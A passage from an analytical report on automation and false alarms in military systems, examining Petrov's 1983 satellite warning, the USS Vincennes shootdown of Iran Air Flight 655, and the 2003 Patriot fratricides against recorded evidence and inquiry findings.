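According to a case study by Chatham House, a London research institute, Petrov compared the readings from other Oko satellites and found that they matched the first warning. The system was designed so that several satellites could watch the same area, partly to make it unlikely that sunlight would blind them all at once. If the others independently reported the same launches, sunlight must have triggered false detections on satellites in different positions at the same time, which the published reconstruction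 does not explain. Podvig's account mentions only that the crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. Reflected sunlight is still the best available explanation, and the only one with any official support, but the details about the clouds remain conjecture.

The software may have contributed to the false alarm as much as the sunlight did. Forden and colleagues describe how American warning satellites scanned the Earth every ten seconds and compared each bright spot with the scans before and after. Between scans, a real missile would usually have moved to a different square of the image, each square being about 1 km across, while most natural reflections would have barely moved. Soviet computers on the ground could in principle have applied a similar test, but it is unknown whether they did so in 1983.

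### What Petrov did

Petrov first received a warning of a single launch. Within minutes the computer reported four more, and its warning changed to "missile attack." The console displayed the highest reliability rating for this information.

While his crew checked the equipment, Petrov looked for visual confirmation and did not get it. Podvig writes only that the visual check did not confirm a launch, whereas Chatham House says poor weather prevented confirmation. Seeing no exhaust was good evidence against an attack if the operator had a clear picture of the missile fields, but no evidence either way if he could not see them.

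Petrov then reported to the command center of the early-warning army, the next level up, that he judged the alarm to be false. Some accounts omit this report. Forden and colleagues wrote that he "took no action," and Forden wrote that he refused to pass the alert to his superiors. But the computer had already passed it on. Podvig believes that the alarm went automatically up the whole chain to the General Staff, the top of the military command. According to *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an unsigned and weakly sourced list on the website GlobalSecurity, it reached the warning system's own command post and went no further. In both accounts, the warning left Serpukhov-15 without Petrov's approval.

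### His reasons

Petrov was far from certain. The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world* quotes him as saying he was "only 50/50." He told Hoffman about a funny feeling in his gut, and he also gave reasons that can be examined separately.

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm is that nobody starts a war with five missiles. His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles could do little damage to Soviet forces. This reasoning about what an attacker would want is sound in general, but Soviet leaders also feared a decapitating strike, which might need far fewer missiles than an attack on all their forces. The reasoning also worked only because the false alarm happened to be small. Forden thinks that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false launches, the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles by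 mistake. Petrov would have had no such reason to doubt an attack as large as the false one on NORAD's screens in 1979.

Petrov also distrusted the system, which he knew well. TIME reported that he had helped design and install the control center, and Chatham House adds that he had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. He found the top reliability rating suspicious because he did not think the system could technically produce one in those conditions. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The satellites also carried explosives that went off if they lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 destroyed themselves this way before engineers removed the explosives in 1983. His distrust was reasonable, but it would have made him just as likely to dismiss a genuine warning of a few missiles.

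Petrov's third reason, listed in both Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) and Shipler (2022), was the lack of radar confirmation. However, Soviet radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning of missiles that took about 30 minutes to arrive. Even in a real attack, they would have detected nothing for about the first 15 minutes, so the lack of detections was not yet evidence of a false alarm. Chatham House describes Petrov as reporting first and then waiting to learn whether he was right. If that order is correct, the radars confirmed his judgment afterwards and were not much of a reason for it.

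Petrov's presence at the console was also luck, since he was covering for a sick colleague. Bruce Blair, an American nuclear security expert who knew him slightly, believed that Petrov had not been trained to accept a computer's assessment as final, which suggests that another officer might have confirmed the alarm. Some evidence, however, indicates that Soviet officers in general were more skeptical than this. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centers of the Strategic Rocket Forces an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, because the others recognized the order as a mistake. The comparison is loose, since those officers belonged to a different service and had no missiles on their screens, but it makes Petrov's doubts look less unusual.

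### Whether he prevented a war

Physics Today states that if the United States had launched an attack, the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated, and credits Petrov's judgment with averting nuclear war. This assumes that Soviet commanders would have acted on a satellite warning. Podvig's main objection is that their procedure did not allow for it. He reconstructs the procedure roughly as follows:

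1. The warning system raised an alarm and indicated its scale, such as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch.
2. The command centers of the early-warning army and of the Air Defense Forces assessed it, followed by the General Staff. These were the three levels above Petrov.
3. The General Staff's duty officer set up a conference call with the political and military leadership, who could issue a *preliminary command*. In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command made it possible to transmit one.
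4. The General Staff waited for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders decided whether to order a launch.

Podvig argues that even if every level had believed the satellites, the alarm would have led at most to a preliminary command. The procedure would have stopped at the fourth step, because no warheads would have exploded.

The Soviet Union had practical reasons to wait before retaliating. It had no radars near the United States, so satellites could provide a second source of evidence but could not add decision time. In the late 1960s, a government commission had considered launch on warning but recommended absorbing an attack and retaliating with whatever survived. According to one Soviet document, planners expected only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers to survive, enough to destroy 80 targets in the United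 States. Leaders prepared to retaliate on that scale had less reason to fire early.

Earlier false alarms had also reached the high command without causing a launch. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting Party official, without telling his superiors. A simulated Chinese attack appeared at the General Staff's command post. The early-warning army canceled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody had begun the launch procedure.

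Podvig has not always held this view. *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (Podvig, 1994) described both countries' satellites as vital to a launch-on-warning capability, which was an important part of deterrence. His 2000 article with Forden and Postol called the 1983 incident "all but disastrous." His later work draws on sources not available then, including a 2002 interview with a Soviet weapons official and a 2003 book on Soviet nuclear command by Valery Yarynich, so the change probably reflects better evidence. But his later view still depends on the testimony of a few insiders.

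The argument for Petrov's importance starts with the tensions of 1983. President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March and announced a missile defense program two weeks later. NATO was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, had feared an American first strike for years, and as head of the KGB had started a large intelligence operation to look for signs of one. On September 1, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that they took for an American spy plane, killing all 269 people aboard. Ground controllers had ordered the attack without identifying the aircraft. The false alarm came less than four weeks later, and senior officers might not have treated an ambiguous warning calmly, whatever the written procedure required.

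In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was also moving toward launching its missiles while an attack was still under way, which gave early warning a larger role. Russian specialists call this "launch under attack", meaning a launch after the first explosions, though in American usage the term often means launch on warning. The Soviet command system could technically launch on warning as well. In 2000, Forden and colleagues wrote that it was unclear who had the authority to launch in 1983.

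A preliminary command would also have carried risk, because it would have authorized at least one reserve command post to order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Podvig notes that the threshold for issuing the command was not especially high, because it was not a launch order. Chatham House credits Petrov with preventing this step, which is a more defensible claim than its suggestion that the alarm could "very easily" have led to nuclear war.

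A war would have followed only if several levels of command had believed a report of five missiles from a single new sensor and the leaders had then launched without waiting for an explosion. That seems unlikely even in September 1983. Podvig says that the alarm would certainly have been recognized as false at some stage, but the record does not support that certainty. He finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting, but so few documents are available that this is only weakly reassuring. He also concedes that nobody, including Petrov, knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

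Podvig's argument is specific to Soviet practice. Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. He suspects that the wording is partly meant to keep adversaries guessing and that the basic procedure has not changed. If Russia adopted launch on warning in practice, a false alarm would be considerably more dangerous than it was in 1983.

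### Changes to the satellites

Petrov came to believe that the investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat for flaws in a system that the military had rushed into service. He later said that if he had been decorated, someone else would have had to take the blame, above all the prominent scientists who had built the system. The defense minister had what a semi-official history calls a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer. When TIME asked Petrov in 2015 about his heroism, he answered, "Nonsense! I was just doing my job."

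In spring 1984 the Soviet Union placed an Oko satellite in geostationary orbit, where it stayed above one point on the equator. From over the Atlantic, it could watch the American missile fields at the same grazing angle as the other Oko satellites but from a different direction, so the same reflection was unlikely to cause a false alarm on both. Forden and colleagues take the launch as a sign that their explanation is right. This is weak evidence because Podvig's history shows that the Soviet Union had registered the position in 1981 and planned to start using it in 1982. The satellite also provided coverage when others failed, which would have been reason enough to launch it.

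Engineers also modified the hardware and software to filter out rare reflections of this kind. In 1991 the Soviet Union launched the first of a new generation of satellites, reportedly able to detect missiles against the Earth's surface. Forden (2008) wrote that reflections from clouds could still cause trouble, and that Russia kept satellites in two kinds of orbit for that reason. Podvig told Shipler he was fairly confident that Russia's newest satellites, called Tundra, can look down at the Earth, but Postol disagrees with him about the state of the technology. A satellite that can look down can also watch the oceans for submarine-launched missiles, but it has to detect them against sunlit cloud and water, which Oko's grazing view largely avoided.

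## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655: recorded data against what the crew reported

The records from USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner on July 3, 1988, are much better than those from Petrov's control room. Magnetic tapes stored the ship's radar measurements, its computers' data on each aircraft, and many of the operators' button presses. Other recorders kept the ship's radio traffic. A Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, recovered nearly all of the computer data, and a team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared it with the crew's testimony. The Department of Defense published the findings as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report. The public received a heavily cut version in 1988, which differs in important ways from a less censored version.

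The tapes show an airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. Many crew members in the ship's combat information center, the room where officers directed the fighting, remembered an F-14 fighter descending toward them.

### What Aegis did and did not automate

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system whose radar could follow many aircraft at once. Aegis gave each object a numbered track, queried the object by IFF (identification friend or foe) once a minute, and exchanged tracks with other ships over a radio data link. One of its labeling rules that day marked a track "assumed enemy" if the aircraft was flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more, much higher and faster than an Airbus can fly.

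Aegis did not identify types of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed that nobody had advertised it as able to do so, and the ship's radar operators could not judge how large an aircraft was. The crew had to decide whether a track was an airliner or a fighter, and they also had to fire the missiles. The captain turned a key and operators at other consoles completed a series of authorizations, so Aegis was semi-automatic for missiles, in the sense used for Patriot. One short-range gun was set to automatic, but with a hold on its fire.

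The captain and his senior officers watched four large screens that showed each track's position, course and speed on a map. The screens could not show altitude in real time, so it appeared as a number on a small text readout at each console. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, someone had to read the number, remember it, and compare it with the next one.

### USS Stark and the fear of a miss

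The Vincennes crew had reason to fear missing a real attack more than raising a false alarm. On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi fighter hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. Iraq called the attack a mistake. The crew of an American radar plane had told Stark about the aircraft, according to Dotterway's 1992 Naval Postgraduate School thesis on the Vincennes case, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*. The sensors had worked, but nobody judged the aircraft hostile in time, and the frigate never fired a weapon in its own defense.

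The Navy then revised its rules of engagement to make clear that captains did not have to be shot at before responding. A standing order for the Gulf read, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The same order listed the most serious threat as a suicide attack by a craft that seemed to behave normally until the last moment, so crews could not rule out an attack just because an aircraft behaved like an airliner. Under another order, crews had to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy." The Navy had lowered its threshold for treating a contact as hostile, accepting a greater risk of false alarms to reduce the risk of missing an attack, and it had good reason to do so after Stark.

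Recent intelligence also gave the crew reason to suspect a military aircraft. On June 25, Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by airliners and the military. Iranian fighters had flown from there on April 18 during a battle between American and Iranian ships, and the Navy had warned its crews to expect an unusual attack over the July 4 weekend. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners, although Oman's control center handled about 1,775 airline flights in a single week. A crew could easily have learned from this that the aircraft they needed to challenge were almost always military.

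### From takeoff to missile launch

At about 7:00 a.m. local time, the frigate Elmer Montgomery saw Iranian gunboats, eventually 13, near merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Vincennes went to help and sent its helicopter ahead. At 9:45 the helicopter's crew reported that the boats had fired at them. Vincennes and Montgomery closed in at high speed, and Captain Will Rogers of Vincennes asked permission to shoot. The task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, asked him to verify that the boats were not leaving. Vincennes replied that they were approaching, and both ships opened fire at 10:13.

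Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17, 27 minutes late. Vincennes detected it at once from 47 miles away, and an operator gave it the standard label for tracks from Iran. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, which listed the flight for 9:50. The task force had first distributed airline schedules to its ships five days earlier.

At 10:19 the ship began sending warnings on the military distress frequency. Its task force briefing had said that airliners would not answer warnings on that frequency. At 10:20 the ship added the civilian distress frequency. In the same minute the identification supervisor announced that the aircraft had returned a code used by Iranian F-14s, and another operator put "F-14" beside the track on the large screen. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed. To aim the other, the ship turned hard at 30 knots, and books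 and loose equipment fell from the desks and consoles.

At 10:21, with the aircraft 28 miles away, the officer who advised Rogers on air defense told Less that Vincennes would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned back. Less agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he could not check the identification. At about this time, an officer in the combat information center noticed the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR," meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

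Rogers held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals that would identify the aircraft as a fighter. The warnings continued, and the aircraft did not answer. Soon after 10:23:45, when it was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed track data over the internal voice circuit, began reporting that it was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 and 18 seconds later and hit the airliner 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet.

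Fogarty estimated that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and Rogers spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. Waiting longer was risky because the Iranian air-to-surface missile that the crew feared had a range of up to 13 miles, and the ship's own defenses became less effective inside 10 miles.

Rogers gave great weight to the airliner's silence, especially because an Iranian military patrol plane to the west had answered a challenge and promised to stay away. But the airliner's pilot was busy with the climb and with two civilian control centers, and Fogarty thought he was probably not listening to the distress frequency. Even if he was, the warnings addressed an "unidentified aircraft" by course, speed and position, and he might not have realized they were meant for him. Obeying a warning could also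 be dangerous. On June 8, a British Airways flight followed another American warship's instructions to turn and nearly collided with a second airliner.

### The tapes and the testimony

The table compares the recorded altitude of Flight 655 with what members of the Vincennes crew told investigators. The first recorded figure comes from the ship's taped radio warning and the rest from its computer tapes.

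| Distance from ship | Recorded altitude | Altitude crew members recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| about 40 miles | 4,000 feet | 9,800 feet |
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet (one operator), 7,700 feet (another) |
| 10 miles, at launch | 12,950 feet | 10,000 feet (one operator), 7,800 feet (another) |
| 8 miles, at impact | 13,500 feet | 7,000 to 7,800 feet, at 6 miles |

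The recorded climb is hard to dispute because the ship's radar and the airliner's transponder reported altitude by different means, and both showed the aircraft climbing continuously. Operators on USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, also saw it climbing. So did some of the Vincennes crew, since the altitudes they read out in their taped warnings rose from 4,000 feet to 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 between 10:19 and 10:22. The correct altitudes were on the crew's consoles and in their radio warnings, in some cases during the same minute in which other crew members remembered a descent.

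The evidence for what the crew said to one another is much weaker. The report's list of recorded channels does not include the internal circuit that carried the altitude reports, so the coordinator's exact words and their timing depend on memory. The formal hearing opened ten days after the shootdown, but on the evening of July 3 the ship had already sent a written account that put the aircraft at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots. Several witnesses later gave the same altitude, and some of them may have picked it up from that account or from one another.

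### How the airliner became an F-14

Throughout its flight, the airliner sent the code 6760 in Mode III, an identification friend or foe (IFF) mode open to all aircraft. Mode II is a military mode, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft equipped with it. Yet the identification supervisor reported Mode II, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. This false code has a fairly convincing mechanical explanation.

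He was using a separate IFF console that received replies from one small patch of sky. Selecting a track set the patch to the track's current position, but the patch did not follow the aircraft. The tapes show that he selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. By then the airliner's symbol on his screen had moved toward the ship, but the console was still set to receive replies from the airport. Atmospheric conditions that morning let radar and IFF signals travel unusually far along the surface of the sea. A military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered, and its reply would have appeared to belong to the airliner.

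Investigators never identified that aircraft. The main Aegis computer, which matched IFF replies to tracks, never held a Mode II (military) reply for the airliner, and when the information coordinator queried the airliner again, he got only a Mode III reply. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, noted that the military code appeared only once. After that reading, the air defense team was convinced the aircraft was an F-14. Two other operators also remembered seeing the military code on their own consoles. Some crew members may have heard a report of an F-14 even before the IFF reading. They thought it came from the ship's signals intelligence room, but the operator there denied making it.

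### Why they thought it was descending

Crowe called the altitude error "by far the most puzzling mistake," and the inquiry did not resolve it. Fogarty leaned toward a psychological explanation. He had asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who reached Bahrain after the hearing closed. They proposed *scenario fulfillment*, in which a person unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they already expect to happen. By this account, the information coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking, and he expected an attacking aircraft to descend. He also thought the officer in charge of the air defense consoles was weak and inexperienced, so he took the lead himself. He broke into the circuit at every opening to keep the senior officers from forgetting the aircraft, and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

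Scenario fulfillment could explain why most of the errors pointed toward an attack, and why several people made them. But it is hard to test, because it could explain almost any error in that direction, whatever the operators had seen. It also doesn't explain why several operators misremembered the civilian code 6760 as 6675, a simple memory error that made the aircraft look no more or less hostile.

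Fogarty also suggested that the coordinator had confused altitude with range, which was falling. The coordinator might have called out only the range, which others took for altitude, or he might have read the wrong number from his screen. Crist described the coordinator's reports as a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly what reading miles as thousands of feet would produce, so 11 miles becomes 11,000 feet and 10 miles becomes 10,000. The coordinator testified that the aircraft was at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. This confusion seems the best explanation for the reports that reached Rogers in the last half minute. It cannot explain why operators remembered a descent beginning between 25 and 20 miles, or the figure of 7,800 feet. Fogarty attributed one memory of 7,800 feet to the wreckage, which fell through that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

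Rogers argued for a third explanation, that the crew had confused two aircraft because of a change in track numbers. The computer records in the less censored version of the report give the sequence:

1. At 10:17 Vincennes numbered the airliner 4474 and reported it to other ships over the data link.
2. At 10:18 Sides, which had detected the same airliner, reported it as 4131. The Vincennes computer correctly recognized that these were one aircraft, kept the number 4131 and dropped 4474.
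3. At 10:21 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and sent out 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away.
4. At 10:22 an operator on Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds. The readout would have shown an aircraft at 11,900 feet, flying at 448 knots, 110 miles to the southeast. The number left the system 40 seconds later.

Anyone who still thought of the airliner as track 4474 could therefore have looked up that number on the computer and received correct data for a different aircraft. The most suggestive evidence of this is that two crew members remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots. Both speeds are within 3 knots of the strike aircraft's 448, while the airliner never exceeded 385 before the missiles hit.

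The risk lay in the old track number, 4474, which had belonged to two different aircraft within five minutes. Fogarty wrote that no "track crossover problem" had occurred because the link had never carried two aircraft under the number 4131, which is true but does not address the reuse of 4474.

To try to settle the matter, Dotterway used regression and correlation to compare the altitudes, ranges and speeds the crew remembered with the recorded ones. She also interviewed Rogers. She concluded that the data supported his argument and that stress had mattered less than the inquiry thought. *The Vincennes incident* (Roberts and Dotterway, 1995), which she wrote with her thesis adviser, returns to the possibility that the crew had mixed up the numbers, but acknowledges that many questions may never have full answers.

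The main weakness of the theory is that a person who looked up 4474 would also have seen a range of 110 miles, when everyone knew the supposed attacker was within 25 miles. The report describes only one such lookup, and it does not name that operator among those who reported a descent. The strike aircraft also cannot explain the memory of 9,800 feet at about 40 miles, because it did not yet have the number 4474. Statistical agreement among memories is weak evidence when the witnesses had been talking to one another. Still, nobody can rule out that Rogers, his air defense adviser or the tactical action officer looked at the wrong aircraft, because the investigators could not recover what the three had called up on their consoles.

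These explanations can be combined, because an officer who expects a descent is less likely to question a number that seems to confirm one, whether it came from the range column or from another aircraft. In each case the display made the error easier to make and harder to catch. An arrow on the large screen indicating that the aircraft was climbing would have shown everyone that the coordinator was wrong, including Rogers, whose own screen stayed on the gunboats throughout.

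### USS Sides

Operators aboard Sides locked a fire control radar onto the same aircraft and read civilian codes beginning with 67. Two of them correctly concluded that it was a "Haj" flight, the crews' nickname for this regular Iran Air service. They said they told the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Another man in the room described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft.

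The captain of Sides decided that the aircraft was no threat because its course would take it past his ship, it emitted no fighter radar signals, earlier flights had been harmless, and he considered the F-14 a poor weapon against ships. He noted its altitude, 11,000 feet, and turned his attention to the Iranian patrol plane. He had not necessarily concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. His reasoning about its course also did not apply to Vincennes, because the aircraft was heading toward that ship.

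The Department of Defense report lists no message from Sides to Vincennes questioning the identification, though Sides did broadcast the last warning on the civilian frequency, about half a minute before Rogers turned the key. The reasons the frigate's crew did not pass on their doubts can only be inferred. The two operators' judgment seems to have reached the tactical action officer and gone no further, and the captain of Sides had already concluded that his own ship was not in danger. Rogers also commanded air defense for the whole force and had just received tactical control of Sides. Anyone on the frigate who objected would have had to contradict him over the radio with about a minute left.

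### What the inquiry concluded

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, that no American had been negligent, and that Iran shared the responsibility because it had let an airliner fly over a battle. He recommended no discipline and concluded that Aegis had performed excellently. But he also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

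The two senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's report disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist singled out Rogers's air defense adviser, who had passed on the claim that the aircraft was descending as fact without checking the readout in front of him. Crist wrote that this "may have been pivotal." Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. Crist has the better case. Rogers had already declined to fire at 20 miles, when he believed he was facing an F-14 that ignored warnings, so something changed his mind in the last minute and a half. The shorter distance was one factor, and the reported descent was another. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

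Crist had also given a letter of censure to one officer, whose name is redacted. Crowe objected that such letters are supposed to be private, that this one could not stay private after all the publicity, and that the officer's performance was not culpable. The Secretary of Defense then ordered the letter withdrawn, according to the Department of Defense's public version.

In response to the errors, Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and an IFF console that followed the selected track. He also wanted missile exercises to include drones flying like airliners, and he asked the Navy to study stress in crews that operate such systems. He proposed no change to the rules of engagement. Crist promised to correct the order that labeled every track from Iran an assumed enemy. Crowe added that the screens should show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and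 that Aegis displays needed more human engineering. The Navy later supported research on better decision aids.

He also criticized how Rogers had organized his team. For the Gulf deployment, Rogers had moved his best air defense officers to the seat beside his own, leaving the air defense consoles under a man who had not finished qualifying for the post. The officer advising Rogers from that seat also had to handle radio reports to Less about the air and surface fights, which left him little time to check anything. The arrangement removed the person who should have caught a wrong altitude before it reached Rogers.

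### What the public report left out

The most serious omission concerns where the ship was. The less censored version contains the finding that Vincennes "entered the territorial waters of Iran during the engagement." The public version leaves that line blank, along with most of the rules of engagement. Those rules forbade entering Iranian waters except to pursue an attacker that still posed an imminent threat. Readers in 1988 therefore knew neither that the ship had crossed the line nor what would have justified it. Instead they could read the ship's warnings to the airliner, in which it described itself as operating in international waters. (This may have been true when it sent them, as the report gives no time for the crossing.)

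The inquiry excused Rogers mainly because he was fighting the gunboats, and Crowe went further than Fogarty and put the principal blame on Iran for starting that fight. Whether Vincennes had to pursue the boats is therefore a central question, even though entering Iranian waters did not cause anyone to misread an altitude. Rogers testified that he was ready to disengage until the boats turned toward him. Fogarty accepted this and found that both Rogers and Less had applied the rules correctly, but the public had no way to judge.

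The public version also omits the line about HMS Manchester reusing the number 4474. It still includes the five-second lookup of that number, which makes little sense without that line.

Other limits came from the inquiry's design. Fogarty was a staff officer at Central Command, investigating ships under that command and reporting to its commander. He did not examine the decision to send an Aegis cruiser into such narrow waters. Crowe defended that decision as the best protection against Iranian shore-based missiles. Iran had not supplied the flight recorder or wreckage. The report records what people on Sides thought but says little about why a correct judgment 18 miles away made no difference.

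### How far this was a failure of automation

The ship's computer system showed the correct altitude and transponder code, but the officers believed one another instead, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. Rogers's air defense adviser explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything," because he had reacted to people he knew and thought reliable. Rogers did not normally read the text display himself because his operators were better trained to do it.

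Aegis slowed the launch by requiring the officer running the air defense consoles to choose a weapon and authorize it in the right order. He pressed the wrong buttons several times, and each time the computer prompted him to select a weapon. Meanwhile, the missile operator requested a guidance radar more than 20 times, but the computer rejected the requests because nobody had completed the authorization. The delay did not save the airliner because nobody used the time to check its altitude.

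Several design faults contributed to the shootdown. The IFF console could attach a reply from the airport to an aircraft that had already left, the data link reused a track number within minutes, and the screens the senior officers watched did not show altitude. The large screen also drew the airliner's route as a single line, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. The flight was only about three and a half miles from the center, well inside the corridor, but Rogers took this as a sign that it was hostile. The sensors and tracking software worked, but the system presented their data to the crew poorly.

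A fully automatic ship might still have shot down Flight 655. The identification rule for high, fast aircraft would not have flagged it. But Crowe argued that the false F-14 code made no difference. Without it, he argued, Rogers would still have had to treat the aircraft the same way, as an "assumed hostile" that had come from a military airfield, was closing on the ship and was not responding to its warnings. If Crowe was right, software that applied those criteria to accurate data would also have fired.

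## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: boards of inquiry and human-factors studies

Fifteen years after Vincennes, the US Army went to war in Iraq with Patriot, a system that did apply criteria of this kind in software and could fire based on the result. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on the night of March 22, 2003, and a US Navy F-18 on April 2, killing three airmen in all. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. The batteries were there to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. In both shootdowns, the operators believed the aircraft was a missile.

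Less evidence is public about the Patriot shootdowns than about the Vincennes. Britain published a six-page summary of its inquiry into the Tornado shootdown. US Central Command released short summaries of its findings, and the one on the F-18 came out more than 20 months after the shootdown. The Defense Science Board's full report and the report of the Army's board of inquiry are both classified. Outsiders know the Army report mainly from phrases quoted by Hawley, the Army psychologist who had warned about Patriot's automation.

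### How Patriot classifies a track

Patriot's software has to classify what kind of object a track is and identify whose it is. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists location, speed, electronic emissions and the reply to an IFF query as the evidence the software uses for identification. A ballistic missile heading for coalition troops could only be Iraqi, so once the software had classified a track as a ballistic missile, its identity seemed to follow.

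Identification and engagement have separate settings, so a crew can let the computer identify tracks and still decide on each launch, or leave both to the computer. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation on which semi-automatic mode fits roughly at level five and automatic mode at level six.

The modes are adjacent on this scale, but Hawley thought the difference between them was large. In automatic mode, the operators had few "decision leverage points," places where they could influence the engagement logic before it produced a launch. They could do little except let the system engage or stop it.

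This was acceptable in Safeguard, the antimissile system that Patriot's automatic logic came from. Once commanders authorized it, Safeguard's computer was to fight the battle largely by itself. Almost anything falling toward the United States from the edge of space during a nuclear attack would have been hostile. The designers had good reason to favor shooting, because a mistaken shot would have wasted an interceptor, while a missed warhead could have destroyed its target. But over Iraq in 2003, there were more than 4,000 coalition flights for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged, and a mistaken shot could kill an allied crew.

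The Army came to rely on automatic mode gradually. Upgrades from 1988 onward gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because the engagements were too fast for semi-automatic mode. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near-fratricides in that war. He says the Army came out of it overconfident, then cut crew training and used less experienced crews. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

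In a 1992 working paper, Hawley had objected to the Army's assumption that crews could supervise heavy automation without much preparation. He recalls a senior member of the Army's investigating team telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. He was not arguing for manual control, and a 2005 paper with the same title describes modern air defense as too complex and fast to run without heavy automation.

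### The Tornado

The Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2:48 a.m. local time it was at 17,938 feet and had just begun to descend. The crew of a Patriot battery, watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it by IFF, got no answer and fired. Their missile killed both men in the aircraft instantly.

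According to the Ministry of Defence, the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found eight contributory factors:

- **Classification criteria.** Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to include a descending Tornado.
- **Rules of engagement.** The rules for self-defense had no adequate safeguard for a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.
- **Firing doctrine and training.** The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Training covered generic threats, with little on those specific to Iraq or on recognizing false alarms.
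- **Autonomous operation.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery, and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- **The battery's IFF procedures.** It had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used over Iraq.
- **The Tornado's IFF.** The transponder had a fault.
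- **Routing and airspace control.** The planners who wrote the return procedures had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.
- **Instructions to aircrew.** The guidance on flying without IFF was misleading.

The board thought the missing communications equipment might also explain the missing Mode 1 codes, so these factors may not have been independent. McCarthy's MIT thesis on the incident, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), lists among the requirements for preventing such accidents a second way to identify aircraft when the main one fails. This battery should have had two ways to identify aircraft, the Mode 1 codes and the battalion's picture of the airspace, but the late shipment of communications equipment may have left it with neither.

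The transponder's failure was hard to notice. Ground crew had tested its encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a type of power failure that the cockpit might not display. The navigator checked the switches at the right times, and they were set correctly. The crew had a procedure for returning with a failed transponder, but they had no way of knowing that theirs had failed.

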